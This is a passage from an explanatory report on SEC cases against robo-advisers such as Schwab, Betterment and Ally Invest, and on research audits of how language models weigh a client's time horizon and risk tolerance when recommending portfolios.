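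Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. It put a fixed percentage of each account in cash and deposited it at its own bank. The bank lent the money at higher rates than it paid the clients, and by 2018 Schwab had earned almost $46 million from the difference, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains. Schwab's managers set the cash allocations in advance to meet minimum revenue targets, but Schwab told clients that the allocations were determined by a disciplined method of portfolio construction.

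In *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the SEC said that Schwab's internal analyses had shown the robo-adviser's cash allocations would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. Seward & Kissel note that the cash lowered returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have, while Schwab advertised "no hidden fees". Schwab paid $45.9 million in profits, $5.6 million in interest and a $135 million penalty.

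Schwab did not admit the findings. In a statement printed in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, it called cash "a key component of any sound investment strategy" and said that its recommendations reflected each client's goals, time horizon and risk profile. This defense is reasonable for some clients, since cash reduces risk, but it does not address the SEC's complaint about why Schwab had chosen those amounts and what it had told clients about them.

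Private plaintiffs had challenged the allocation more directly, in a class action alleging that Schwab breached its fiduciary duty by putting too much of clients' money in cash. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads, Filings* (2022) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit on June 7, 2022, six days before the SEC settlement. That suit had failed, at least at that stage, but the SEC's claims about disclosure led to one of the largest payments by any robo-adviser.

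Betterment also sold tax-loss harvesting. Between 2016 and 2019, it changed how often its software checked for losses but didn't tell clients, and it failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some of them. Two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting losses for others. The SEC (2023) found that these problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment also changed its contracts without advance notice, which the SEC treated as a breach of fiduciary duty. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went toward compensating the affected clients.

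Of these cases, Betterment's is the best example of harm from faulty software, but the SEC mainly charged the company with misdescribing the service and lacking adequate compliance policies. The SEC did not claim that tax-loss harvesting was wrong for the clients who missed out on it.

The SEC's 2024 cases against Delphia and Global Predictions concerned "AI washing", or false or exaggerated claims about using AI. Delphia told investors that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, although it had not developed that capability. Global Predictions, the company behind PortfolioPilot, falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both firms had to pay because of these claims. The cases did not depend on how well investments were chosen.

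### Ally Invest's 30 percent in cash

In September 2019 Ally Invest introduced a robo-adviser account with no advisory fee, partly to attract inexperienced investors. Ally put 30 percent of each account in cash and the rest in securities. For three years it recommended this account by default to new robo-adviser clients.

The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), describes how clients' cash earned money for Ally's corporate group. An outside clearing broker held the cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's. The banks paid interest to the clearing broker, which passed part of it to Ally's brokerage firm. Ally's bank also earned money by lending its share of the deposits. The group therefore earned more when clients held more cash.

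Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk, but not that it had chosen 30 percent partly to replace the income it lost by charging no advisory fee. Until October 2022, it also said that it managed portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing risk against expected return, though it applied the theory only to the securities. The SEC found that Ally had violated section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, an antifraud provision that can be violated through negligence alone. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings.

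An account that keeps 30 percent in cash could hold too much cash for one client and too little for another, because their deadlines differ. Ally reported nearly 80,000 advisory clients in 2025, though not all of them necessarily had this account.

If a young client invests $10,000 for thirty years, and securities earn 6 percent a year while cash earns 1 percent, she would end up with about $57,400 by holding only securities. Keeping 30 percent in cash would lower her overall return to 4.5 percent a year and leave her with about $37,500. The cash protects her in a crash, but she may not need that protection for decades.

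The woman with the house deposit would have 70 percent of it in securities. A one-third fall in stock prices would again cost her $14,000 if these were all stocks, or $7,000 if half were bonds that kept their value. Either loss could stop her from buying the house in three years, so a 30 percent buffer is probably too small for her.

These examples do not prove that Ally gave anyone unsuitable advice, because an adviser can choose securities to allow for a fixed share of cash. A client who should have 49 percent of her money in stocks can have that if stocks make up 70 percent of the 70 percent not held in cash. The cash then replaces bonds and may cost her little. The arrangement fails at the extremes, because nobody can have more than 70 percent in stocks, and a client who needs nearly all her money to be safe depends on Ally choosing very safe securities. The SEC did not describe in its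 order how Ally matched securities to each client's horizon.

The SEC treated Ally's disclosure violation as lasting until August 2025, when Ally updated its disclosure document to explain the conflict. The SEC did not find that Ally had to reduce the cash allocation or vary it with the client's deadline. Under the SEC's theory, Ally could have kept the 30 percent cash allocation from the start if it had properly explained its reasons.

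Disclosing the conflict helps Ally meet its duty of loyalty, but it does not make such an account suitable, and the duty of care still applies. A client can understand that Ally profits from her cash and still hold too much or too little of it.

### Why disclosure has dominated

The SEC did not find in any of these eight cases that a robo-adviser had misjudged a client's time horizon or risk capacity. It came closest with Schwab, whose cash allocations it found would lower returns under most market conditions, but it charged Schwab with misleading clients about those allocations. Regulators may have penalized unsuitable automated advice in cases outside these eight. A settled order covers only the violations the agency chose to charge, so Ally's settlement did not establish that its portfolios were suitable.

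The SEC's current leadership partly explains the Ally case. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* notes that this was the first action against a robo-adviser under Paul Atkins, the present chairman. In all but one of its fiduciary-duty cases under Atkins, the SEC has relied on the duty to disclose material conflicts of interest. That duty comes from *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, a 1963 Supreme Court case about an adviser that secretly traded in the stocks it recommended. The SEC has generally not relied on its own 2019 interpretation, which also covers the duty of care.

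The SEC brought the earlier cases under two previous chairmen, Jay Clayton and Gary Gensler, so Atkins's preferences cannot explain them. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* notes that the SEC has kept the theory behind the Schwab and Ally cases through a change of administration.

Disclosure cases are also easier to prove. Wealthfront published one sentence about wash sales, and the SEC could compare it with what the software did. The SEC did not need to show that clients had lost money. Stradley Ronon observes that the SEC did not find that Ally had harmed investors and did not order it to repay anyone. To show that a portfolio was unsuitable, the SEC would need to know what a client had told the firm and why no reasonable adviser would have recommended that portfolio to her.

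Yet a suitability case should be easier to make against a robo-adviser than against a human adviser, because one bad row in the robo-adviser's table is evidence about every client in that row. It is still hard to show that the row is wrong. A firm that put 51 percent of a 27-year-old's retirement savings in stocks could defend that choice, and so could a firm that put in 90 percent. A firm would find it much harder to defend putting 70 percent in stocks for clients who had three-year deadlines and no other savings.

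A short questionnaire can hide that kind of mistake. The second service in FINRA's sample could have given the woman an aggressive portfolio, and nothing in its records would have shown that she was saving for a house. An examiner could criticize the firm for asking too little, as the SEC's staff did in 2021, but could not tell from the file which clients had unsuitable portfolios. Stocks also rose in most of the years these cases cover, so many people who took too much risk would have had no loss to complain about.

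The SEC can deal with poor questionnaires through examinations, which lead to private letters rather than public orders. According to Manatt, the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 include whether automated recommendations are consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. An examiner following those priorities could ask Ally how it chose securities for a client who needed her money in three years, even though the enforcement case was about Ally's disclosures.

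## How language models weigh a client's horizon and risk tolerance

Several research teams have varied the facts about invented or real clients and compared the portfolios that language models recommended. In all of these audits, the client's stated risk tolerance had a large effect on the recommendations, but the results for time horizon differed.

In an early test of GPT-4, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023) found that the model's portfolios reflected a client's risk tolerance but hardly changed with the investment horizon. The test used only four client profiles, according to CXO Advisory's *GPT-4 as Financial Advisor*, and age and horizon changed together, so it could not separate the effect of being 30 from that of having forty years to invest. In a later summary with the same title (2023), the team suggested that human advisers draw up the client's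 risk profile and let GPT-4 turn it into a portfolio.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 32 models and 64 profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. Ross and Lo report that these models also followed stated risk tolerance, and that Fieberg's team considered this broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. Merton's formula supports that view, but not for a client who needs a fixed sum on a fixed date.

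### How much one answer decides

Ross and Lo built their 1,000 client profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the whole range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics nearly independent. Age and savings were almost unrelated, so any effect of age on the portfolio could not be due to savings. Clients were 25 to 75 years old and had one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. Their investment timelines were 1 to 5 years, 5 to 15, 15 to 30, or more than 30.

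Each model received a profile and a menu of 20 products. It had to choose some of the products, assign them percentages adding up to 100, and explain the choice. The menu ranged from savings accounts and short-term Treasury bonds to growth stocks and cryptocurrency, so a safe portfolio was always available.

To find out what drove the portfolios, Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class, they fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the percentage of the portfolio in that class from facts about the client. When the surrogate is a random forest, it repeatedly splits clients into smaller groups using questions such as whether the client is an aggressive investor. In the surrogate for stocks, a fact is important if splitting clients by it produces groups whose members have similar stock percentages.

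Feature concentration (FC) measures how far one fact dominates. It squares each fact's share of the total importance and adds the squares:

FC = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + ... + s_k^2

The k shares add up to 1. If ten facts matter equally, FC is 10 × 0.1^2 = 0.1, and if only one fact matters, FC is 1. For the percentage that GPT-4o put in stocks, risk tolerance had a share of 0.882. Its square is 0.778, and the reported FC was 0.780, so the other facts together added only 0.002. FC means little if the surrogate predicts badly, but here the surrogate explained about 88 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's stock percentages.

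Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. They compared the models to decision trees in the abstract of an earlier version of the study.

The newer models relied less on any single fact about the client. Risk tolerance carried 69 percent of the weight for stocks in GPT-5.4 Nano, 55 percent in the full-size GPT-5.4 and just under 54 percent in GPT-5.4 Mini. The last two figures are below the 57 to 88 percent that Ross and Lo give for most of their models. In the full-size model, the client's liquid assets predicted the cash holding better than risk tolerance did, which is sensible. But the investment timeline was not the strongest predictor for any asset class in any of the four models.

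That would be harmless if a sensible adviser's portfolios showed the same thing, so it helps to work out what a sensible rule would look like by this measure. Suppose an adviser puts 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent in stocks according to the client's risk tolerance, but only 20 percent for anyone who needs the money within five years. If all combinations of tolerance and timeline are equally common, risk tolerance accounts for between 42 and 56 percent of the variation in stock percentages, and the timeline for the rest. (The figure is a range because part of the variation comes from the two facts acting together.)

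GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano are well above that range, so they probably did not apply a limit of this kind. GPT-5.4 and Mini fall inside it, but they could have applied one only if the timeline carried nearly all the remaining weight. According to Ross and Lo, GPT-5.4 weighed the facts more evenly than that.

### The effect of web search

Chat assistants can often search the web, so Ross and Lo repeated the test with a search tool. The model almost never used the tool unless the instructions required it to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before advising.

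Search reduced the weight of risk tolerance in some cases. Risk tolerance's share fell from 82 to 42 percent for GPT-4o's cash holdings, but rose from 53.5 to 62.5 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini's stocks. The result for GPT-4o's stocks is unclear because Ross and Lo report a 16 percent rise in concentration, which is hard to reconcile with the fall they list in risk tolerance's share, from 88 to 81 percent.

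Search also spread each portfolio over more products and, in all three GPT-5.4 models, made different clients' portfolios more alike. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between GPT-5.4's client portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43. One plausible reason is that every portfolio now drew on the same current rates and products.

Two other language models compared GPT-5.4's written explanations and generally preferred the ones it produced with search, which cited current rates and more of the client's circumstances. A firm could therefore file a persuasive explanation that mentions the client's three-year deadline even if the deadline had barely affected the portfolio. To check the deadline's effect, a reviewer would have to change it and ask the model again.

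### Three portfolios and a stronger effect of time

A later audit from Bond University in Australia, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026), found that the client's horizon strongly affected which portfolio the models chose. The audit tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 client profiles, asking each model about each profile five times. Every client had $200,000 to invest, and the model had to pick one of three mixes of stocks and bonds, with 30, 60 or 90 percent in stocks. The prompt listed each portfolio's expected return, volatility and worst historical loss.

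The profiles combined three levels of risk tolerance with horizons of 5, 15 or 30 years and goals of retirement, education or a house deposit. Income, age, gender, ethnicity, family and type of employment also varied.

To measure each fact's effect, Agliata and Hasso fitted a statistical model that predicted the chosen portfolio from all nine facts, then refitted it without that fact. The first five rows of the table give a standard test statistic for how much worse the predictions became. A larger number means the fact mattered more.

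| | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Without time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Without goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Without income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Without age | 80 | 43 | 287 |
| Share of recommendations with 30% in stocks | 48.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Share of recommendations with 60% in stocks | 31.9% | 30.8% | 49.8% |
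| Share of recommendations with 90% in stocks | 19.4% | 22.1% | 22.4% |

Horizon ranked second to risk tolerance in all three models and nearly matched it in Claude. These statistics measure how much the predictions depend on horizon, but not how many percentage points a client's stock allocation falls when her horizon drops from fifteen years to five. Agliata and Hasso leave out the coefficients for horizon and risk tolerance because the models' answers were sometimes too uniform for reliable estimates. In some groups, for example, every client described as conservative got the portfolio with the least in stocks.

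The figures for the client's goal are encouraging for the woman with the house deposit. If a retirement saver had an even chance of getting one of the riskier portfolios, an otherwise identical client saving for a house over the same horizon would have a chance of about 7 percent with GPT 5.5, 14 percent with Gemini and 39 percent with Claude. All three models therefore treated a house deposit as a reason for caution, separate from the horizon, though Claude did so much less. Claude also recommended more risk for education savings than for retirement, while the other two recommended less.

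Each model recommended the same portfolio all five times for most profiles, from 83 to 92 percent depending on the model. All three models recommended the same portfolio for only 73 percent of profiles. When Claude and GPT 5.5 differed, Claude recommended the riskier portfolio for 253 clients and the safer one for three.

A 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and thirty years until retirement had an estimated 4 percent chance of getting a 90 percent stock allocation from GPT 5.5, 17 percent from Claude and 37 percent from Gemini. Agliata and Hasso chose this client because he was close to the boundary between two portfolios, so most clients would see smaller differences between the models.

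### Why the two audits differ

The two audits measured importance differently, but we can compare them crudely by calculating each fact's share of the total of the Bond University statistics for all nine facts. Risk tolerance then accounts for 54 percent in GPT 5.5, 58 percent in Gemini and 49 percent in Claude, and the horizon for 42, 39 and 45 percent. These are not shares of variation in Ross and Lo's sense, so small differences mean nothing. But the figures for risk tolerance are similar to Ross and Lo's figures for stocks in GPT-5.4 and Mini. The audits' results differ mainly in the remaining weight, nearly all of which went to the horizon in the Bond University audit.

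The choice of models probably explains part of this. Agliata and Hasso tested three companies' most capable models in May 2026, whereas Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI models, including the much older GPT-4o and two small versions of GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo's results suggest some improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 may have improved further. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so neither audit describes exactly what a user would get in December 2026.

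The task also differed. A model choosing among three portfolios only has to decide how much risk the client should take, which depends directly on the horizon. A model choosing among 20 products must also decide between kinds of bonds and whether to use an education savings plan. For instance, the main predictor of how much money went into tax-advantaged accounts was whether the client had an education goal. The difference in tasks cannot be the whole explanation, however, because risk tolerance also had more influence than the horizon on the percentage going to stocks.

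How the prompts presented the client may also have mattered. The Bond University prompt gave the client's risk tolerance, goal and horizon in a single sentence, and wording such as "investing for a house deposit with a 5-year time horizon" linked the horizon to the goal. Ross and Lo's profiles contained more facts, including debt, education and investment experience, and their shortest timeline ran from one to five years. The range "1-5 years" does not distinguish a tax bill due next spring from a house purchase five years away, so it gives less reason for a strong response.

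Running both designs on the same models would show which of these differences matters most, but no one has done so. The Bond University result shows that recent models can use a horizon when a short prompt states it clearly and asks only for a level of risk. Ross and Lo's result gives reason to doubt that they will do so when the request is longer and messier.

### A lifetime of following the advice

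Real requests are often short and leave out facts that the audits supply. Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write to an AI adviser, first describing their finances and then asking how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and each question averaged 27. About a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount, and 40 percent of people mentioned their attitude to risk when asking about investments.

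The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from age 22 to 89. Each year, the simulation picked a request from someone of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's wages, job changes and market returns.

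In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asks for "slow gain" in a "somewhat safe way". GPT-5.2 advised starting an emergency fund with $1,000, building it up to three to six months of expenses, and investing in a broad stock index fund or a target-date fund. GPT-5 Mini recorded this advice as $1,000 in bonds and $5,633 in stock funds, which put 85 percent of that year's savings in stocks. A reader who took the advice about six months of expenses more literally would have recorded far less in stocks. The percentages in this study therefore depend partly on how GPT-5 Mini interpreted GPT-5.2's advice.

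The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, which holds that people should keep their spending fairly steady over their lives and usually hold fewer stocks as their remaining wages shrink. On several points, following GPT-5.2 would bring people closer to the theory. Over 99 percent of the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, while a third of the respondents owned none. The simulated people's average stock allocation was about 65 percent. Nearly all of them had substantial savings by 30, while more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000.

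Only 6 percent of people mentioned ready cash, but GPT-5.2 brought it up in 83 percent of the answers, usually by advising people to build an emergency fund. This advice covers part of what the suitability rules call liquidity needs, but it would not reveal a planned house purchase, which is a known expense rather than an emergency.

Other advice departed from the theory. About 31 percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, which suggests that GPT-5.2 used rules of thumb. When simulated people lost their jobs, their spending fell by about half even if they had savings to draw on. The advice favored saving so strongly that the researchers could reproduce it in their economic model only by assuming a client who valued next year's spending about 4 percent *more* than this year's. This time preference is inferred from GPT-5.2's advice to other people, and separate tests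 are needed to learn how it would choose for itself.

GPT-5.2 also did little to correct portfolios that had drifted. If a rising market took someone from 60 to 65 percent in stocks, the advice typically left them at about 65. Choukhmane and colleagues cite earlier research which found that real households reversed about half of such changes. GPT-5.2 probably corrected less because it mostly advised people on where to put new savings and seldom told them to move what they already had. The simulation gave it no memory of earlier years, and an assistant that remembered a user's plan might do better.

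Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with a fuller prompt. They told GPT-5.2 to act as a trained adviser in the client's best interest, listed all her financial facts, and stated what returns to assume. The share of saving rates at multiples of 10 percent halved, and spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. Better prompts can therefore fix some weaknesses, but the portfolios barely changed, and GPT-5.2 still let them drift without rebalancing, despite the instruction to act in the client's best interest.

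The writer's stated gender also made a small difference. When the researchers added a randomly chosen gender to requests that had not mentioned one, describing the writer as a woman lowered the recommended share in stocks and other risky assets by about half a percentage point. In the Bond University audit, however, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended slightly more risk to women than to otherwise identical men.

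### Comparisons with human advisers

Part of the case against the models comes from comparing them with human advisers. Bakshi and colleagues describe a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to the client's declared risk tolerance as the advice of professional and lay advisers.

This does not show which of them was wrong. Earlier research cited by Bakshi and colleagues found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, so a model that follows the client's answer more closely might serve her better. But in Bakshi and colleagues' audit, moving a client's rating from 0 to 10 raised the recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Among American households, the same difference in rating is associated with a stock share only about 9 points higher, after accounting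 for other factors. Households are slow to adjust their investments, so their holdings are a weak guide to good advice. Still, reacting so strongly to one answer is a problem if the client would answer differently next month.

Another comparison seems at first to contradict Rumpf's. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, gave client descriptions to professional advisers and language models (190 advisers and nine AI services, according to Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*). King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports that most of the AI set-ups recommended more cautious portfolios than the humans did and responded less to differences in clients' circumstances. However, some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched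 the overall spread of the human advisers' recommendations.

Both findings can be true, because a model may react strongly to a client's risk rating and weakly to their other circumstances, as Ross and Lo found in GPT-4o. The studies also used different models and clients.

The human advisers in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study were also biased, tending to recommend portfolios like their own. Over twenty years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up and £230,700 under the average human recommendation. An adviser's fee of 1 percent a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300. For a client who needs her money in three years, the extra caution may be worth the lower return.

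### Judging suitability without a correct portfolio

No single portfolio is correct for a client, so Ross and Lo test only whether the facts that ought to matter affect the model's recommendation. This test can reveal a serious fault even when the right percentage is unknown. If a model recommends 70 percent in stocks to an aggressive client with thirty years to invest, and still recommends 70 percent when the same client needs a fixed sum in three years and has no other savings, at least one recommendation is hard to defend.

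The rules require an adviser to consider the client's facts, but not to let every fact change the portfolio. Savers fifteen and thirty years from retirement might reasonably get the same mix of investments. Ross and Lo therefore go too far in saying that advice resting on a single fact is unsuitable by the legal standard. An average over 1,000 invented clients also cannot show that any one of them received unsuitable advice.

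A model's strong response to the horizon doesn't prove that its advice is suitable either. If a model cut an aggressive client's stocks from 90 to 60 percent because she was buying a house in five years, it would score well on sensitivity, but losses on the remaining stocks could still leave her unable to buy. In the Bond University audit, even the safest choice held 30 percent in stocks. The prompt gave its worst historical loss as 16 percent, or about $9,600 for the woman with $60,000. The models could not recommend a savings account, and the instructions forbade them to refuse or to send the client elsewhere for advice.

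Models can also defer too much to a client's reluctance to take risk. When Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households with a risk rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age, wealth or horizon. Clients are entitled to refuse risk, but a 30-year-old saving for retirement gives up a lot by never owning stocks. A competent adviser would make sure she knew that before accepting her answer.

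The most useful test of suitability would focus on clients for whom only a narrow range of portfolios is defensible. A researcher could describe a client with a high risk tolerance who needs her money in one, three or five years, specify whether she could postpone that deadline, and vary her other savings. If the available products included savings accounts and short-dated bonds, the researcher could count how often a model recommends a portfolio that no reasonable adviser would defend. Ross and Lo's study included the products needed for such a test, and Agliata and Hasso published a prompt about a 28-year-old aggressive investor saving for a house deposit in five years. Neither study reports how often the models recommended too much risk for clients like these.

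Such a test would still give the model the deadline, whereas a real assistant may have to ask for it. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025) studied conversations in which a model first drew out the client's preferences and then discussed investments. The models often matched human advisers at drawing out preferences but struggled when a client's needs conflicted, as those of the woman with the deposit do.

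## Models' own time and risk preferences, and how framing shifts them

An assistant that recommends a portfolio without asking when the client needs her money in effect assumes a date. Researchers have looked for such assumptions by asking language models, with no client involved, to choose between getting imaginary money sooner or later. In these experiments, a "preference" is only a regular pattern in the answers, since a model has no use for the money.

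### Measuring patience

The method comes from research on people. A subject chooses repeatedly between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and the researcher looks for the discount rate that best explains the choices. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the delayed sum, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed sum is worth to the subject today. The discount rate k measures impatience.

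Suppose someone must choose between $50 today and $60 in 30 days. If her k is 0.013, the later sum is worth 60 / (1 + 0.013 × 30) = $43.17 to her, so she takes the $50. If her k is 0.0025, it is worth $55.81, so she waits. The two options are equally attractive when k is (60/50 - 1) / 30, or about 0.0067, so her choice shows whether her k is above or below that. A few dozen choices with different sums and delays narrow the range.

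Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 such choices, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a k of 0.0025. The larger Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude each had a k of 0.0016. The comparison group in the original study of people had a k of about 0.013, so the models looked five to eight times more patient.

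That result did not hold under a different method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues next kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and raised or lowered the later sum until the model's answer switched. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, which made it less patient than the people. When it had to explain its reasoning first, it switched on only 10. On the rest it kept choosing the immediate sum even when the later one was twenty times larger, such as $31 today over $620 in a week.

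The questionnaire's k also doesn't predict choices about larger sums. At Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. But in a separate test, it chose the $100,000 in 97 percent of the prompts that set no deadline. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, quoting a single k as a model's level of patience would be a mistake.

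Earlier models looked impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that, at interest rates from 5 to 200 percent a year. GPT-3.5's choices did not change with the interest rate. GPT-4's did, but it was much less patient than people. Asking GPT-4 to explain its choice made it more patient, the opposite of what happened with Qwen3-4B.

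Goli and Singh also posed their questions in 22 languages. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can describe future events without using a future tense. Some studies of people report a similar pattern. The pattern would be a defect in financial advice, because a German speaker buying a house in three years has the same deadline as an English speaker. But Goli and Singh had the models make choices as survey respondents and did not ask them for advice.

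Instructions can shift these choices too. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices change when the prompt stresses the future rather than the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future, but adjusted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

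### A choice with a deadline

A patient model might still ignore a client's deadline, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a separate test in which a deadline makes one answer wrong. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which varied the deadline, the order and labels of the two options, and the surrounding scenario.

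If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so the correct choice is the same for a patient model and an impatient one. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year sum.

| Stated deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
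| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B and the main subject of the study, chose money that could not arrive in time in 47 to 53 percent of cases. It mostly chose whichever option came first rather than guessing at random. When the researchers swapped the two options, the model chose the same one in only 6 percent of pairs at one year and at five years, and in none at two years. The size of the later reward made almost no difference.

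Leading models did far better, with the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 choosing correctly in 95 to 100 percent of the cases with deadlines of one to five years.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models reached their answers by a crude rule, taking the early money for any deadline under ten years. But with payments only at six months and ten years, that rule gives the right answer, so the test cannot distinguish it from a calculation. Moving the later payment to four years would separate the two. The longest deadlines provide better evidence for their view. At 20 and 50 years both payments arrive in time, yet the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on which option was presented first.

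Only the top row of the table bears on a default horizon. With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose to wait ten years, whichever sum came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum in 62 percent of cases overall, but in 100 percent when that sum came second and 23 percent when it came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly. Neither of these two models showed much of a default in this test beyond a tendency to pick the second option.

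GPT-5.4 chose to wait in 62.5 percent of cases when the later payment was $100,000, and in every case for the two larger sums. These choices are reasonable and don't show unusual patience, either. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over the nine and a half years between the payments takes a return of about 18.5 percent a year, and turning it into $500,000 takes 40 percent. Most people who didn't need the $20,000 would do well to wait.

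Most models also chose options that met the deadline more often when the prompt presented the decision as a committee's or stressed the tradeoff, and less often when it presented the decision as a personal choice. The effect of the personal framing is a concern for financial assistants because people consult them about their own money. In one pair of prompts, deleting the sentence that set an eight-month deadline changed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choice from $20,000 in six months to $500,000 in ten years. A client who forgets to mention a planned house purchase leaves out much the same information.

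Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They copied activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. This and other methods located the preference mainly in the second half of the network, with a strong contribution from one attention layer, which carries information between words. They could also shift the preference through steering, which adds a fixed pattern of activity to the model as it runs. At the best setting, steering multiplied the relative odds of long-term over short-term text by about 3.4, but stronger steering damaged the model's writing. They did this in one small model and did not test the effect on a recommended portfolio.

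### Default investor profiles

Answering a broker's risk questionnaire is closer to giving financial advice than choosing between two payments is. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 on Charles Schwab's questionnaire. The prompt told each model only to suppose it was an individual investor, and each model completed the questionnaire 100 times.

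Nearly all the answers fit a long-term investor. Of the 300 completed questionnaires, one had a horizon of less than three years and six had three to five years, all of them from GPT-4o. The woman with the house deposit would belong with those seven. GPT-4o's risk profile came out as moderately aggressive, and the other two models' as moderate. Gemini's answers were highly consistent from run to run, while GPT-4o's varied the most.

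Adding a few facts about the investor changed the profiles. GPT-4o's average risk score fell from about 30 for an investor in her twenties to 20 for one in her fifties. Its horizon score fell from about 18 for someone with above-average wealth to 10 for someone with below-average wealth, which makes sense if poorer people are more likely to need their savings soon. Gemini's horizon score stayed at 18 at all three wealth levels.

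These are older models, and the prompt gave them no goal. Individual investors who fill in a broker's form are often saving for retirement, so a long horizon is a fair guess about them in general. The guess becomes a problem only if an assistant applies it to a particular client without checking.

### Expected value and fear

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models choose more consistently when they reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, took a gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum and refused when it was lower. A model following this rule would choose a 10 percent chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen3-4B also showed little sign of loss aversion, the usual human tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain.

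This kind of consistency doesn't serve most clients well. In Merton's formula, an investor who cares only about the average return has zero risk aversion, and if she can't borrow, she puts everything in stocks whether her deadline is three years away or thirty. If an assistant applied its own rule to the house deposit, it would consistently recommend all stocks, which would be badly wrong for that client.

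Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B still required less extra money for a longer wait than for a shorter one. Qwen3-8B required more for the longer wait, which is the normal pattern.

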